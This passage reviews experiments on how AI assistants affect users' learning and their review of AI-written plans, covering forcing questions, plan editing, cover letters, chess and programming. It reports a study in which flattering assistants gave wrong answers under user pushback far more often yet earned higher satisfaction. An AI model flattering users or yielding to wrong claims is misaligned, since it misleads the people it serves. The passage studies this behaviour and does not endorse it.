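After the first brief, Kewenig and colleagues asked people to rate how helpful the AI tool was, from 1 to 5. Those with the panels rated it 4.40, compared with 4.77 for those without. The group with the panels also felt less in control (3.78 against 4.09) and reported a higher workload (4.71 against 3.96 on a ten-point scale). The workload difference almost disappeared on the second brief, when the panels were gone.

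One likely reason is that people could easily see the extra 11 minutes the panels took, but not the benefit. Each person worked either with the panels or without them, so nobody could compare the brief she had written with the one she would otherwise have produced. People may also credit a tool only with what it does for them. If the manager spends ten minutes working out which steps depend on the refrigerators, she may well think of the result as her own work and remember the assistant as the thing that kept asking questions.

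Ease can also mislead people about how much they have learned. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues randomly assigned students in introductory physics courses at Harvard to classes in which they worked actively on the material or to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors. Both groups got the same content and handouts. The students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less.

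In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), thirty students took notes on three short lectures, each with a different kind of AI help. The assistant gave them full structured notes every minute or two, brief summaries about every 15 seconds, or just a transcript. They could drag any of this into their own notes. On a test without notes, they averaged 13.9 points after the lecture with summaries, 11.9 after the one with a transcript and 10.3 after the one with full notes.

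The students then revised their answers with their notes open. Those who had received full notes still scored lowest, at 12.1, compared with 15.3 for those with summaries, even though their notes were nearly twice as long. One student said, "I thought notes would help, but then I couldn't remember where it is." Students had changed 40% of the summaries they used but only 8% of the points they took from the full notes.

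Even so, when surveyed after the test, the students preferred the full notes, mainly because they were easy. But their opinions partly matched their performance. They rated the full notes above the transcript but not clearly above the summaries. When asked whether taking notes with the AI had improved their understanding, they gave the summaries the highest average rating, in line with the test results. The transcript took the most effort but produced only middling scores, so this experiment does not support making students work as hard as possible either.

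People don't always underrate the harder option. In the randomised trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they had learned more from an active session than from a lecture. The researchers suggest that more advanced students may be better at judging their own learning. If so, a manager on her third move might appreciate a good question about dependencies that would irritate a newcomer.

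It is also possible that users with a brief to finish were reasonably calling the panels less helpful. The panels made people take about 70% longer and improved the first brief by less than a tenth of a point on the AI judge's scale. The case for the panels depends on what people learn from using them, which a question about the tool's helpfulness doesn't measure.

### What satisfaction scores can tell a designer

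A company that tested the Microsoft panels against a plain chatbot and kept whichever got the better ratings would drop the panels, regardless of whether or how much they improved the work. Earlier research on decision aids found the same problem. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI recommendations more than explanations did, but they also found a trade-off between how well people did with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited most, which an average rating would not show.

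Users' ratings of an assistant can change even when the quality of the result does not. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 198 people draft two emails and then revise them with feedback from an assistant. The assistant was either an ordinary one, one told to flatter them mildly or strongly, or one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. In separate tests where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the strongly flattering version 9%. Across the email task and a second study of policy discussions, people found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Yet the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly, so the higher satisfaction scores reflected a more agreeable assistant rather than better writing. An assistant that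 tells the manager her moving date is unrealistic will probably get slightly lower ratings for doing so.

Users' sense of ownership rose with all of Chen and Gero's designs, including User Echo, where recall barely changed, so feeling more ownership doesn't necessarily mean remembering more. Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, raised ownership by making people with short prompts hold down the submit button or move a slider back and forth, which encouraged them to write more. When the researchers added AI-generated suggestions for expanding the prompt, people wrote even longer prompts but felt no more ownership, perhaps because the extra ideas weren't theirs.

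Designers can also increase users' sense of ownership without asking them to think more. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), people who wrote with AI help reported less workload and less ownership, while the quality of their text stayed about the same. Matching the AI's suggestions to the writer's style restored some of that sense of ownership without changing the workload, and people used slightly more of the AI's text. The manager might likewise feel that a plan was hers because it sounded like her, and still not know why the vaccines have to wait.

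Low ratings aren't a reliable sign that a design is working either. Of Chen and Gero's six designs, Think Multiplier and Timer Lockout caused the most frustration, but Elenchus led to better recall with somewhat less frustration. A designer who took complaints as evidence of learning could end up defending the four-key version. Ratings are still useful for finding out whether people will keep using a feature, which can't help them if they switch it off.

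## Experiments on judging and following a plan the AI has written

Many assistants now show users a plan and wait for approval before starting work. The clinic manager doesn't have to draft anything, but she still has a chance to think about the twelve steps before anyone acts on them. How much she gains from this depends on whether people who review a plan notice its flaws and come to understand it.

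### Where forcing questions come from

One way to make people review a plan properly is to ask them a forcing question. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace these questions to medicine and aviation in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Flight crews and surgical teams go through checklists, and a doctor may have to pause for a "diagnostic time-out" or name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. These practices are meant to interrupt a quick judgment long enough for the person to analyse the case.

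In 2021, *To Trust or to Think* applied the idea to advice from AI. Buçinca and colleagues proposed that people settle on a general rule about when to follow an AI and apply it to good and bad suggestions alike, rarely analysing each one. This would explain why adding explanations doesn't seem to reduce overreliance, since someone who has already decided that the AI is competent has little reason to check its reasoning. People may also just want to save effort. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across many kinds of tasks.

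Most research on forcing questions has used single recommendations, which a person can only accept or reject. A plan can go wrong in more ways, since it may include a mistaken step, omit a necessary one, or rest on a false assumption even when every step is sensible.

### Asking what a plan takes for granted

Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review AI output for five writing tasks, such as analysing reviews of a productivity app or tidying up the minutes of a city council meeting. For each task, people clicked a button and saw a plan, followed by a draft based on it. Everyone saw the same plans and drafts, which the team had prepared with GPT-4o. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate flaw: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. The drafts based on those three plans repeated the flaws.

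People first rated how ready the output was for use. What they had to do next depended on their group:

- The assumptions group (45 people) picked a step and said what the AI had assumed when it wrote that step. They could choose from a list or write their own answer.
- The what-if group (50 people) named the most critical step and said what would happen if it changed or failed.
- A third group (59 people) answered both questions.
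- A control group (60 people) just clicked "Proceed".

Everyone then rated the output again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted it as overreliance when someone accepted a flawed plan or draft in their feedback.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, a statistically significant difference (χ² = 10.25, p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect size, Cramér's V, was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. For groups of this size, that means a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points if people accepted between a fifth and four fifths of the flawed outputs.

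No other difference in overreliance was significant, including the one between the assumptions question and no question. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively, and it did have the best results. But the what-if group did worse than people who just clicked "Proceed", so part of the gap may come from the what-if question distracting people. Answering both questions had no clear benefit over answering one.

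The statistical test also wrongly treated 285 judgments as if they came from 285 people, when 95 people had each judged three flawed outputs. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fitted a second model, which allows for repeated judgments and covers accuracy on all five tasks. Its adjusted accuracy is 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group, the reverse of the order in the first analysis. Accuracy in the model is also highest for the flawed outputs, whereas in the raw results it was lowest for them. As published, the two analyses contradict each other, but the team describes them as consistent, so they most likely swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in the model. If so, 33% is the assumptions group's share of wrong judgments, and the finding holds.

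Average workload did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.39), whereas all six of Chen and Gero's chatbot designs raised it. A short question about a plan seems to be one of the less demanding kinds of friction.

People who answered both questions found them more helpful than people who answered only one, but answering both did not reliably reduce overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues write that users found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but the difference was not significant. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each question, six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question.

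### Catching a flaw and understanding a plan

The assumptions question came with answer options that GPT-4o had written for each step, while the what-if question used the same template for every plan. Only the group asked about assumptions therefore got hints about their particular plan. A what-if question that named a specific risk might have done better, so it is too early to conclude that assistants should ask about assumptions and drop what-if questions.

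The flaws were also in the plans from the start. When the supplier called, the manager needed to know what would happen if step five came a month late, which is a what-if question. If Ghosh and colleagues had changed the circumstances and asked people to revise the plan, the results for the two questions might have been reversed.

Overreliance is not a measure of understanding. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) tested understanding more directly by asking people who had reviewed an AI agent's completed work to identify the steps and tools it had used and to answer questions about the process. These tests mainly show whether people know what the agent did, but the manager also needs to know why the steps come in that order.

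The interviews do show how a question can lead someone to a plan's assumptions. One participant had skimmed a draft and did not know how to start checking it. The assumptions question sent this person back to one step, which turned out to rely on information missing from the source material. In the clinic plan, the equivalent would be noticing that step five assumes the refrigerators are in stock.

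The questions may also help simply by making people read the plan. Of the 12 people interviewed, five went to the draft first and three consulted the plan only when they needed it. Programmers interviewed for *Waypoint* also described skimming plans before approving them. Both questions led people to read steps they had skipped and to return to the source material. Zhi and colleagues found that people with constant access to a chatbot opened fewer documents, so sending people back to the sources could be very useful.

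### Choosing the more helpful of two plans

An assistant could write two plans and let the manager choose, instead of questioning her about one. This only works if people can tell which plan will help them. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they can.

The team took 300 maths and trivia questions that require several steps and had AI models write two plans for each. The plans described what to work out or look up but never gave the answer. A user first saw both plans and picked the one she expected to help more. She then got one of the two at random, regardless of her choice, and had three minutes to follow it one step at a time, using a calculator for maths or a web search for trivia. In all, 126 people made 5,584 choices between plans and 4,388 attempts to follow one.

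To find out which plan was more helpful, Balepur and colleagues could not just compare average scores, because stronger users might happen to get the worse plan. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of questions together:

chance of a correct answer = *S*(*c* × (user's skill − difficulty of the question with this plan))

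*S* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, with 50% at zero, and *c* is how sharply the chance of a right answer changes with skill. If *c* is 1 and a user's skill is one unit above the question's difficulty, she has a 73% chance of being right. If the other plan makes the question one unit harder, her chance falls to 50%. The difficulty estimate also uses the time users took to answer correctly. Of two plans for the same question, the one with the lower difficulty is more helpful.

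The team then checked how often various predictors picked that plan. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Predictor | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan most users preferred | 52% | 56% |
| The plan GPT-4o judged more helpful to users | 59% | 56% |
| The plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57% | 63% |
| The plan preferred by reward models (range of six) | 51–60% | 51–53% |

A reward model is a program trained to score answers, usually to match people's preferences. None of the predictors did well. Users were right about 54% of the time overall, but with 300 questions the margin of error is almost six points, so they may have done no better than chance.

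These percentages probably understate the predictors' skill, because only about seven people, on average, followed each plan. When two plans were almost equally good, chance could easily determine which one counted as more helpful, so even a perfect judge would score well below 100% on such pairs.

Another of the team's comparisons avoids this problem. Users got a plan at random, so some followed the plan they had picked and others followed the one they had turned down. Accuracy and speed rarely differed between the two cases. This is stronger evidence that users' choices were a poor guide to which plan would help, though it could also mean that the two plans in many pairs were about equally good.

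### What people liked about a plan

Users tended to prefer plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. For trivia questions, they also preferred plans that repeated more of the question's wording. These features and a few others explained 12% to 14% of the variation in users' preferences. They explained far more of the variation in the preferences of GPT-4o and the reward models, 37% for maths and 58% for trivia. They explained almost none of the variation in how helpful the plans were, although shorter plans did help somewhat with trivia.

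Balepur and colleagues also read the 129 cases in which most users had preferred the less helpful plan. One question asked how many three-point shots a basketball player averages per game if she scores 345 points in 15 games and makes four free throws and five two-point shots per game. One plan used totals for all 15 games and divided at the end. The other divided first, which gives 23 points per game and makes the arithmetic much easier. Most users preferred the first plan, perhaps because the method was more familiar. Only 30% of those who followed it answered correctly on the first try, while everyone who followed the second did.

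The first plan was correct, but people made mistakes carrying it out. When the team examined 100 failed attempts by users and AI agents with the least helpful plans, most of the failures came from carrying out a valid step badly. Likewise, "Transfer the vaccines" is a correct step, but the manager can't tell from reading it how easily it could go wrong.

For someone who just wants the result, however, the same experiment supports taking the AI's plan. Users could turn down the supplied plan and write their own, and those who did were slower and less accurate. Even the worse plan of a pair was often better than none. Users chose when to write their own plan, perhaps out of overconfidence, so this comparison was not randomized, and writing may have used up some of their time. But a GPT-4o agent, which had no such choice, also did better with plans than without them.

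### What training on preferences rewards

These results also matter for training, because developers use people's preferences to train assistants. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the answer they prefer from each pair. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people choose plans by how they look, this process will train the assistant to write plans that look good.

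The clinic manager would probably have rated her plan highly on the day she got it, because it was short, covered what she had asked for and had a date for every step. Her opinion two weeks later would have been much more informative, but a developer who collects ratings only when the assistant answers would never receive it.

Balepur and colleagues did not train an assistant on their data, so they have shown a weakness in the training signal but not how it affects a finished product. They argue that developers should also learn from what happens when people use the answers. That would favour plans that work, but such plans may still not teach the user. Their measure of helpfulness is based on how quickly and correctly people answer with the plan in front of them, which reflects performance rather than learning. Training on this measure would not encourage an assistant to leave two or three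 dependencies for the manager to work out, because that would slow her down.

The models that wrote the plans, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are also much weaker than those of late 2026. Current models probably write fewer bad plans, so choosing the worse of two plans should do less harm. People may not have become better at choosing, though, since a stronger model can also write a more convincing plan. *Waypoint* still relied on the finding in November 2026 but did not repeat the experiment.

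### Editing the plan and checking the work

Approving a plan or picking one takes little effort. Editing a plan is closer to planning, because the user has to decide what the steps should be. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether editing the plan improves the result. In a simulation, 248 participants used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card or booking flights. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out one action at a time.

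The experiment varied participants' involvement in planning and execution separately. Half of the participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps in the plan, and the other half had to use it as it was. Within each half, some approved or corrected every action as the agent worked, and others let it run. Three of the agent's plans were good and three were flawed.

| Task | Quality of the agent's plan (1 to 5) | Quality after editing | Correct result with no involvement | Correct result with both kinds |
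|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 13% |
| Paying a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 75% |
| Booking a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 52% |
| Setting an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 82% |
| Booking flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 90% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 22% |

Editing made all three good plans worse on average and clearly improved only one of the flawed ones. Across the six tasks, people with both kinds of involvement got 56% of the results right, compared with 54% for people with neither, a difference that was not significant.

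Checking the agent's actions was more useful in one case, a trip to Japan. The plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request when carrying it out. People who checked each action could catch this, and about 22% of them got a correct result, compared with about 5% of people who let the agent run, though most people still missed the mistake.

Involvement did not make people better at judging when to trust the agent either. He et al. asked participants whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. Among those who could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan. Those who could edit were about as likely to misjudge the flawed plans. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

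Editing also made people less confident in the plan and increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The loss of confidence was not useful, because it did not occur mainly with the bad plans.

The flaw in the currency plan partly explains these results. The plan put two exchanges into a single step, but this agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped the second exchange. The tutorial explained this rule, but someone could understand currency exchange well and still miss the problem. In general, people found it hard to predict what the agent would do with a given step, whereas the manager knows what her staff will do when she tells them to pack the vaccines.

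The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Even with a good plan, it got the wrong result in 235 of 717 cases. Today's agents would make far fewer mistakes on tasks this simple, so users would have fewer to correct, but a careless edit could still spoil a good plan. An assistant could reduce that risk by showing what each edit would change before the user commits to it, which He and colleagues also recommend. Such a preview might also teach the manager how the steps are connected. If she moved the inspection to the following week and saw the reopening date move with it, she would learn that the reopening depends on the inspection.

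He and colleagues did not test what people understood about the plans they had edited. Someone who made a good plan slightly worse might have learned a lot from editing it, or learned nothing.

### Staying involved and finishing less

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) did measure understanding, with a newer AI model and a harder task. Twenty professionals at a large technology company had half an hour to work with an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so participants had to find a substitute for that information. Without guidance, the agent tended to invent one from the same data it then used for its predictions, so the predictive model looked very accurate but gave no useful information.

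The researchers rated how much of the decision-making each person kept. People who stayed more involved understood their work better (a rank correlation of +0.73, where +1 is a perfect match) but finished less of it (−0.59). Two designers handed in everything the task required but could not answer any of the questions about how their model worked. One data scientist answered all of the questions but completed an eighth of the task.

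These correlations do not show that involvement caused the understanding, because people with more expertise in data science also tended to be more involved. On average, experts scored 51% on the questions and novices 22%. But three of the eight experts, who had left most of the work to the agent, scored zero, so knowing the field did not guarantee understanding. The scoring may also have helped people who worked slowly, since the researchers left out questions about stages that a person had not reached. Because the study had only 20 participants, Ma and colleagues present their findings as ideas for larger studies to test.

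A small experiment with spreadsheets suggests the same thing. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that lets people inspect and change each step as it works. According to the researchers, taking part in the work changed how the 16 participants understood the task, and they caught errors that a review at the end would have missed.

After the main task, Ma and colleagues had everyone improve a flawed plan and review a flawed analysis without AI. The manager faces a similar task when an assistant shows her a finished plan. Participants were fairly good at spotting problems in what the text said. For example, 70% objected to a step that removed everyone who did not use the software from a study of who uses it. But almost nobody caught errors that required checking a claim against the evidence. In one case, the correlations were close to zero, but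 the text went on to explain what a negative correlation would mean, and all 20 participants missed the error.

The manager's plan had an error of this second kind. The delivery date in step five looked as plausible as the other dates, and she could have answered several good questions about the order of the steps without doubting that date.

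## Tests of what people can do after the assistant is gone

The experiments on reviewing plans let people see the plan throughout, so they can't show what people would know without it two weeks later. Tests taken without the assistant come closer to measuring that, and most of them come from schools and programming. Several found that people had learned less with an assistant, but a large set of experiments on cover letters found that they had learned more.

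### School maths with two kinds of chatbot

In autumn 2023, nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey practised mathematics in one of three ways. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions designed to protect learning. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions, on topics that made up around 15% of the semester's curriculum.

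Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) report in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that GPT Base raised students' grades during practice by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. When the students then had to work without AI, those who had practised with GPT Base got grades 17% lower than students who had never had a chatbot. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm, but despite their much higher practice grades, the students who had used it did only about as well as those who had used a textbook.

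Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch", a word Bjork also used. Part of the loss may have come from GPT-4's mistakes in school mathematics, which current models rarely make. A more accurate chatbot would mislead students less, but would also give them less reason to work through a problem themselves.

### Help whenever the learner asks

GPT Tutor limited the help students could get. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani (2025) tested whether learners could limit their own use of help, in a three-month experiment with more than 200 chess club members. Everyone played against a chess engine set to their level and got automatic tips at important moments. Half could also ask for more help at any time, including the best next move.

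Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that players given the extra option of asking for the best move improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the others, and that the gap remained weeks after training ended. They rarely asked at first, but by the end they were asking every three or four moves, although they knew it was bad for them. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one said. Strong players overused the help too. Those who played for enjoyment overused it somewhat less.

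Both groups had AI tips, so this experiment can't show whether either would have learned more without AI. But it shows that offering a more helpful option can harm learning even when people are free to ignore it. An assistant that lets the manager choose between "help me think this through" and "just give me the plan" depends on the manager having the kind of restraint these players lost over three months.

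In a more recent experiment, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could request AI help, and varied the cost of a request. People asked more often when it cost less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and their scores with AI were too optimistic a guide to their scores without it. People who put more independent effort into the puzzles improved more. Because people chose whether to ask, those who would have struggled anyway may have asked most. Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating each person's initial ability, but they can't remove it entirely.

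### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

Unlike students, adults at work have a job to finish, so Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers who had to use Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. None of the 52 participants had used it. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, and a randomly chosen half had an assistant that could write both correctly on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

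Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test. Shen and Tamkin describe this as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The effect size was 0.74, meaning a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore one from the group with AI about 70% of the time. The sample was small, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions. But everyone who had it finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time, so someone who only needed working code was better off with the assistant.

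More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and even the most experienced scored lower on average with AI than without it. General experience seems to give limited protection when the material is new. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors while working and fixed them on their own, which is probably how they learned to recognise errors, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance.

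They also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant, and sorted 24 of them into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Minutes on the task | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
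| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. Shen and Tamkin write that the top three patterns "preserve learning outcomes". That may be true, but nobody assigned people to these patterns, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better at learning new libraries. The comparison also sets the higher-scoring half of these AI users against everyone who worked without AI, which would make almost any group look good.

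The top row is the most interesting for planning because those two people started with finished-looking output and asked about it afterwards. They took less than five minutes longer than the people who handed everything over. If asking questions caused their high scores, the manager could get her twelve steps first and still come to understand them in little extra time. A sample of two is far too small to rely on, but the idea would be easy to test.

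In Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, so they changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. In online experiments without such checks, some people in the no-AI group may be using AI secretly, which would make any difference between the groups look smaller.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

Unaided tests can also cover the work people did. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people suggested ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They had to copy half of the ideas and half of the sentences from a chatbot. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said where each idea had come from.

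| Share of idea sources identified correctly | Person wrote the sentence | AI wrote the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Person had the idea | 92% | 64% |
| AI had the idea | 38% | 79% |

The 38% is below the 50% that guessing would give. When people had written a sentence about an AI's idea, they usually remembered the idea as their own. They also overestimated, by 12 percentage points, how often they had attributed ideas correctly.

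Some of this pattern probably comes from guessing. People saw only the sentences, so they could have reasoned that a sentence in their own style must contain their own idea. The column averages are 65% for sentences people wrote and 72% for sentences the AI wrote, so writing the sentence didn't help people tell their own ideas from the AI's. It mostly made them more inclined to claim the idea as their own. Zindulka and colleagues fitted a model that separates memory from guessing, and report that it supports their conclusion that AI use weakens memory for sources.

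If the manager rewrites the assistant's steps in her own words for her staff, she may later believe she worked out the sequence herself. She would then have little reason to check it when the supplier calls.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) is a much more famous study of memory and AI, but its evidence is weaker. Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 students write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and recorded their brain activity with EEG. The students who used ChatGPT were less likely to be able to quote a sentence from their essays right after writing them. In a fourth session, which only 18 students completed, the ChatGPT group wrote without it and the no-tools group wrote with it. Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that prolonged use might impair learning.

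*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) objects that the sample was too small for so many comparisons, that the EEG analysis had several methodological problems, and that the original paper gives too few details for others to check it. It also notes that the paper contradicts itself about the fourth session, reporting in one place that people who had given up ChatGPT quoted their essays more accurately than people who had just started using it, and in another place the reverse. These objections leave very little support for the claim about lasting harm. The finding about quotation is more believable, since people have trouble quoting sentences they didn't write, but it is weak evidence about what they understood.

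Few studies in this area test people after longer delays. *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which students who had studied new material with ChatGPT remembered less of it on a surprise test 45 days later. This fits the results from school maths and makes it less likely that the harm is just a brief adjustment to working alone.

### Better cover letters after less work

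Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, got the opposite result in three experiments with more than 7,000 people in total. Everyone took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to navigate. In the first experiment, one group then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter alone. A second group had a tool that instantly rewrote the letter according to the principles, and they could edit the result. A third group did not practise. Everyone then had seven minutes to improve a different letter without AI.

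People who had practised with the tool typed about a quarter as much and reported less effort, but they wrote better letters in the test. The effect size was 0.38 compared with practising alone, and 0.41 a day later. Of 150 other people asked to predict the result, 65% expected practising alone to work better.

In another experiment, Lira and colleagues compared the tool with feedback from professional editors, who had 25 years of experience on average. People who had used the tool later scored slightly higher (0.20). An AI model produced these scores by rating how well each letter followed the same five principles that the tool applied. Human readers who chose between pairs of letters saw no difference between the two groups. They did modestly prefer letters by people who had practised with the tool to letters by people who had practised alone. In the first experiment, the tool group's letters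 won 54% of their comparisons, and those of the group that practised alone won 50%.

The last experiment tested why the tool helped. Some people saw a letter the AI had rewritten but couldn't edit it. They spent about two minutes less than those who used the tool and did just as well afterwards. The benefit apparently came from seeing a good example, since editing it added nothing detectable.

### Whether to show the answer

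These results bear on a dispute over whether AI tutors should give students direct answers. Khan Academy advertises that its tutor, Khanmigo, helps students "without giving you direct answers". Lira and colleagues think such designs rest on the mistaken assumption that less effort always means less learning. The results from school maths seem to support Khan Academy, but both sides could be right about different tasks.

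| Task | What the AI supplied | What the later test required | Result, compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GPT Base) | Whatever help students asked for | Solving problems | 17% lower grades than with a textbook |
| Chess | The best move, on request | Choosing moves | Less than half the improvement made with automatic tips only |
| Programming | Working code or explanations | Understanding code and finding errors | Lower scores (0.74) than coding alone |
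| Cover letters | A well-written letter | Improving another letter in the same way | Better letters (0.38) than practising alone |

Readers can see most of what makes a cover letter good. The tool broke up long paragraphs, cut words and added a list with headings, and anyone who noticed those changes could make them in the next letter. A chess move, by contrast, doesn't show why the alternatives were worse. Lira and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics and programming, where the final answer often doesn't show how someone reached it. They don't claim that their result extends to either subject. One would also expect this difference from research on worked examples, since those examples set out the steps.

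What the later test covers also matters. In the cover-letter experiments, everyone had to do almost exactly what the example had shown. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because small mistakes in wording would have affected the scores. But a programmer who had just read two correct programs might have done well on such questions without being able to explain or repair the code. The same AI help might therefore look useful on one test and harmful on the other.

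The studies also differ in how much people could learn from working without AI. In the first cover-letter experiment, people who had practised alone did no better a day later than people who had not practised at all (0.05), so the tool replaced about four minutes of work that taught them almost nothing. Programmers who worked alone, however, had errors to learn from, and students with textbooks could look up a method. AI help reduces learning more when the work it replaces would have taught people something, and researchers need a group that did no practice to find out whether it would have.

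The narrow genre limits the result more than the one-day delay does. Nobody tested whether people who had seen a good cover letter could write a better report, or even a cover letter from scratch. As for the delay, the benefit did not shrink overnight, so people were not just copying an example they had seen minutes earlier. But Roediger and Karpicke's results reversed with a longer delay, so a test after several weeks would be useful.

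### Publication bias in studies of AI and learning

The experiments that found harm are not typical of the published literature, in which most average effects are positive. Those averages have turned out to be unreliable. One widely cited meta-analysis, published in May 2025, recommended that governments promote ChatGPT in education. The journal retracted it in April 2026, citing "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis" (GovTech, 2026). *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reanalysed its data and found no evidence of a benefit after correcting for missing negative results.

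*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (Bartoš, Bujak and colleagues, 2026) combined 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and found severe publication bias. Correcting for it cut the average effect by about two-thirds, to 0.20, with a plausible range of zero to 0.32. Results also differed so much between studies that the effect in a new one could be anywhere from −1.5 to 1.9. That range includes both the harm to the programmers and the benefit to the letter writers, so the average is almost useless for predicting how a particular assistant will affect learning.

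Not every part of the literature has the same problem. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis of generative AI and mathematics, found weak evidence against publication bias and an average benefit of 0.50, though the margin of error reached zero. For programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found no sign of bias and a small average benefit, between 0.06 and 0.21 depending on which study was left out. In both subjects, the average result is more favourable than that of the best-known experiment.

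An average like this can combine tutors that give hints with chatbots that give answers. Bastani and colleagues tested one of each in the same school and got clearly different results. Averaging the two would hide that difference, which is the most useful finding. *Color Me Confounded* makes a related criticism of studies that only compare students with and without ChatGPT, and argues for studying how, for whom and under what teaching conditions it helps.

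Publication bias in favour of positive results also can't explain why some studies found harm. Kewenig and colleagues cite several recent large field studies in which students did better while they had AI and worse in closed-book exams. But they also cite a comparison of courses at a large US university that found no significant effect of ChatGPT's arrival on grades.

### From exams and code to a clinic move

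School and coding experiments mostly involve people who are still learning a subject. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that whether someone is a learner depends on the field and the time, so a professional can be an expert in one area and a learner in another. The clinic manager may have run clinics for fifteen years, but she is a learner when it comes to moving one. She is like the experienced programmers who had never used Trio, so their results are more relevant to her than the students' are.

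Planning also differs from programming in that mistakes often take longer to surface, so working alone teaches less. A programmer who makes a mistake often gets an error message within seconds and can fix it before the quiz. If the manager drafts her own plan and schedules the refrigerators for the wrong week, she may not find out until the supplier calls. She would have done the thinking without the corrections that probably taught the programmers most. The gap in understanding between drafting a plan and receiving one could therefore be smaller than the gap Shen and Tamkin found, unless someone checks her draft.

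An exam also measures a general skill, whereas the manager has to repair one particular plan. The closest match is the programmers' questions about finding errors, which tested whether people could see why something they had just worked with might fail. People with AI fell furthest behind on those questions.

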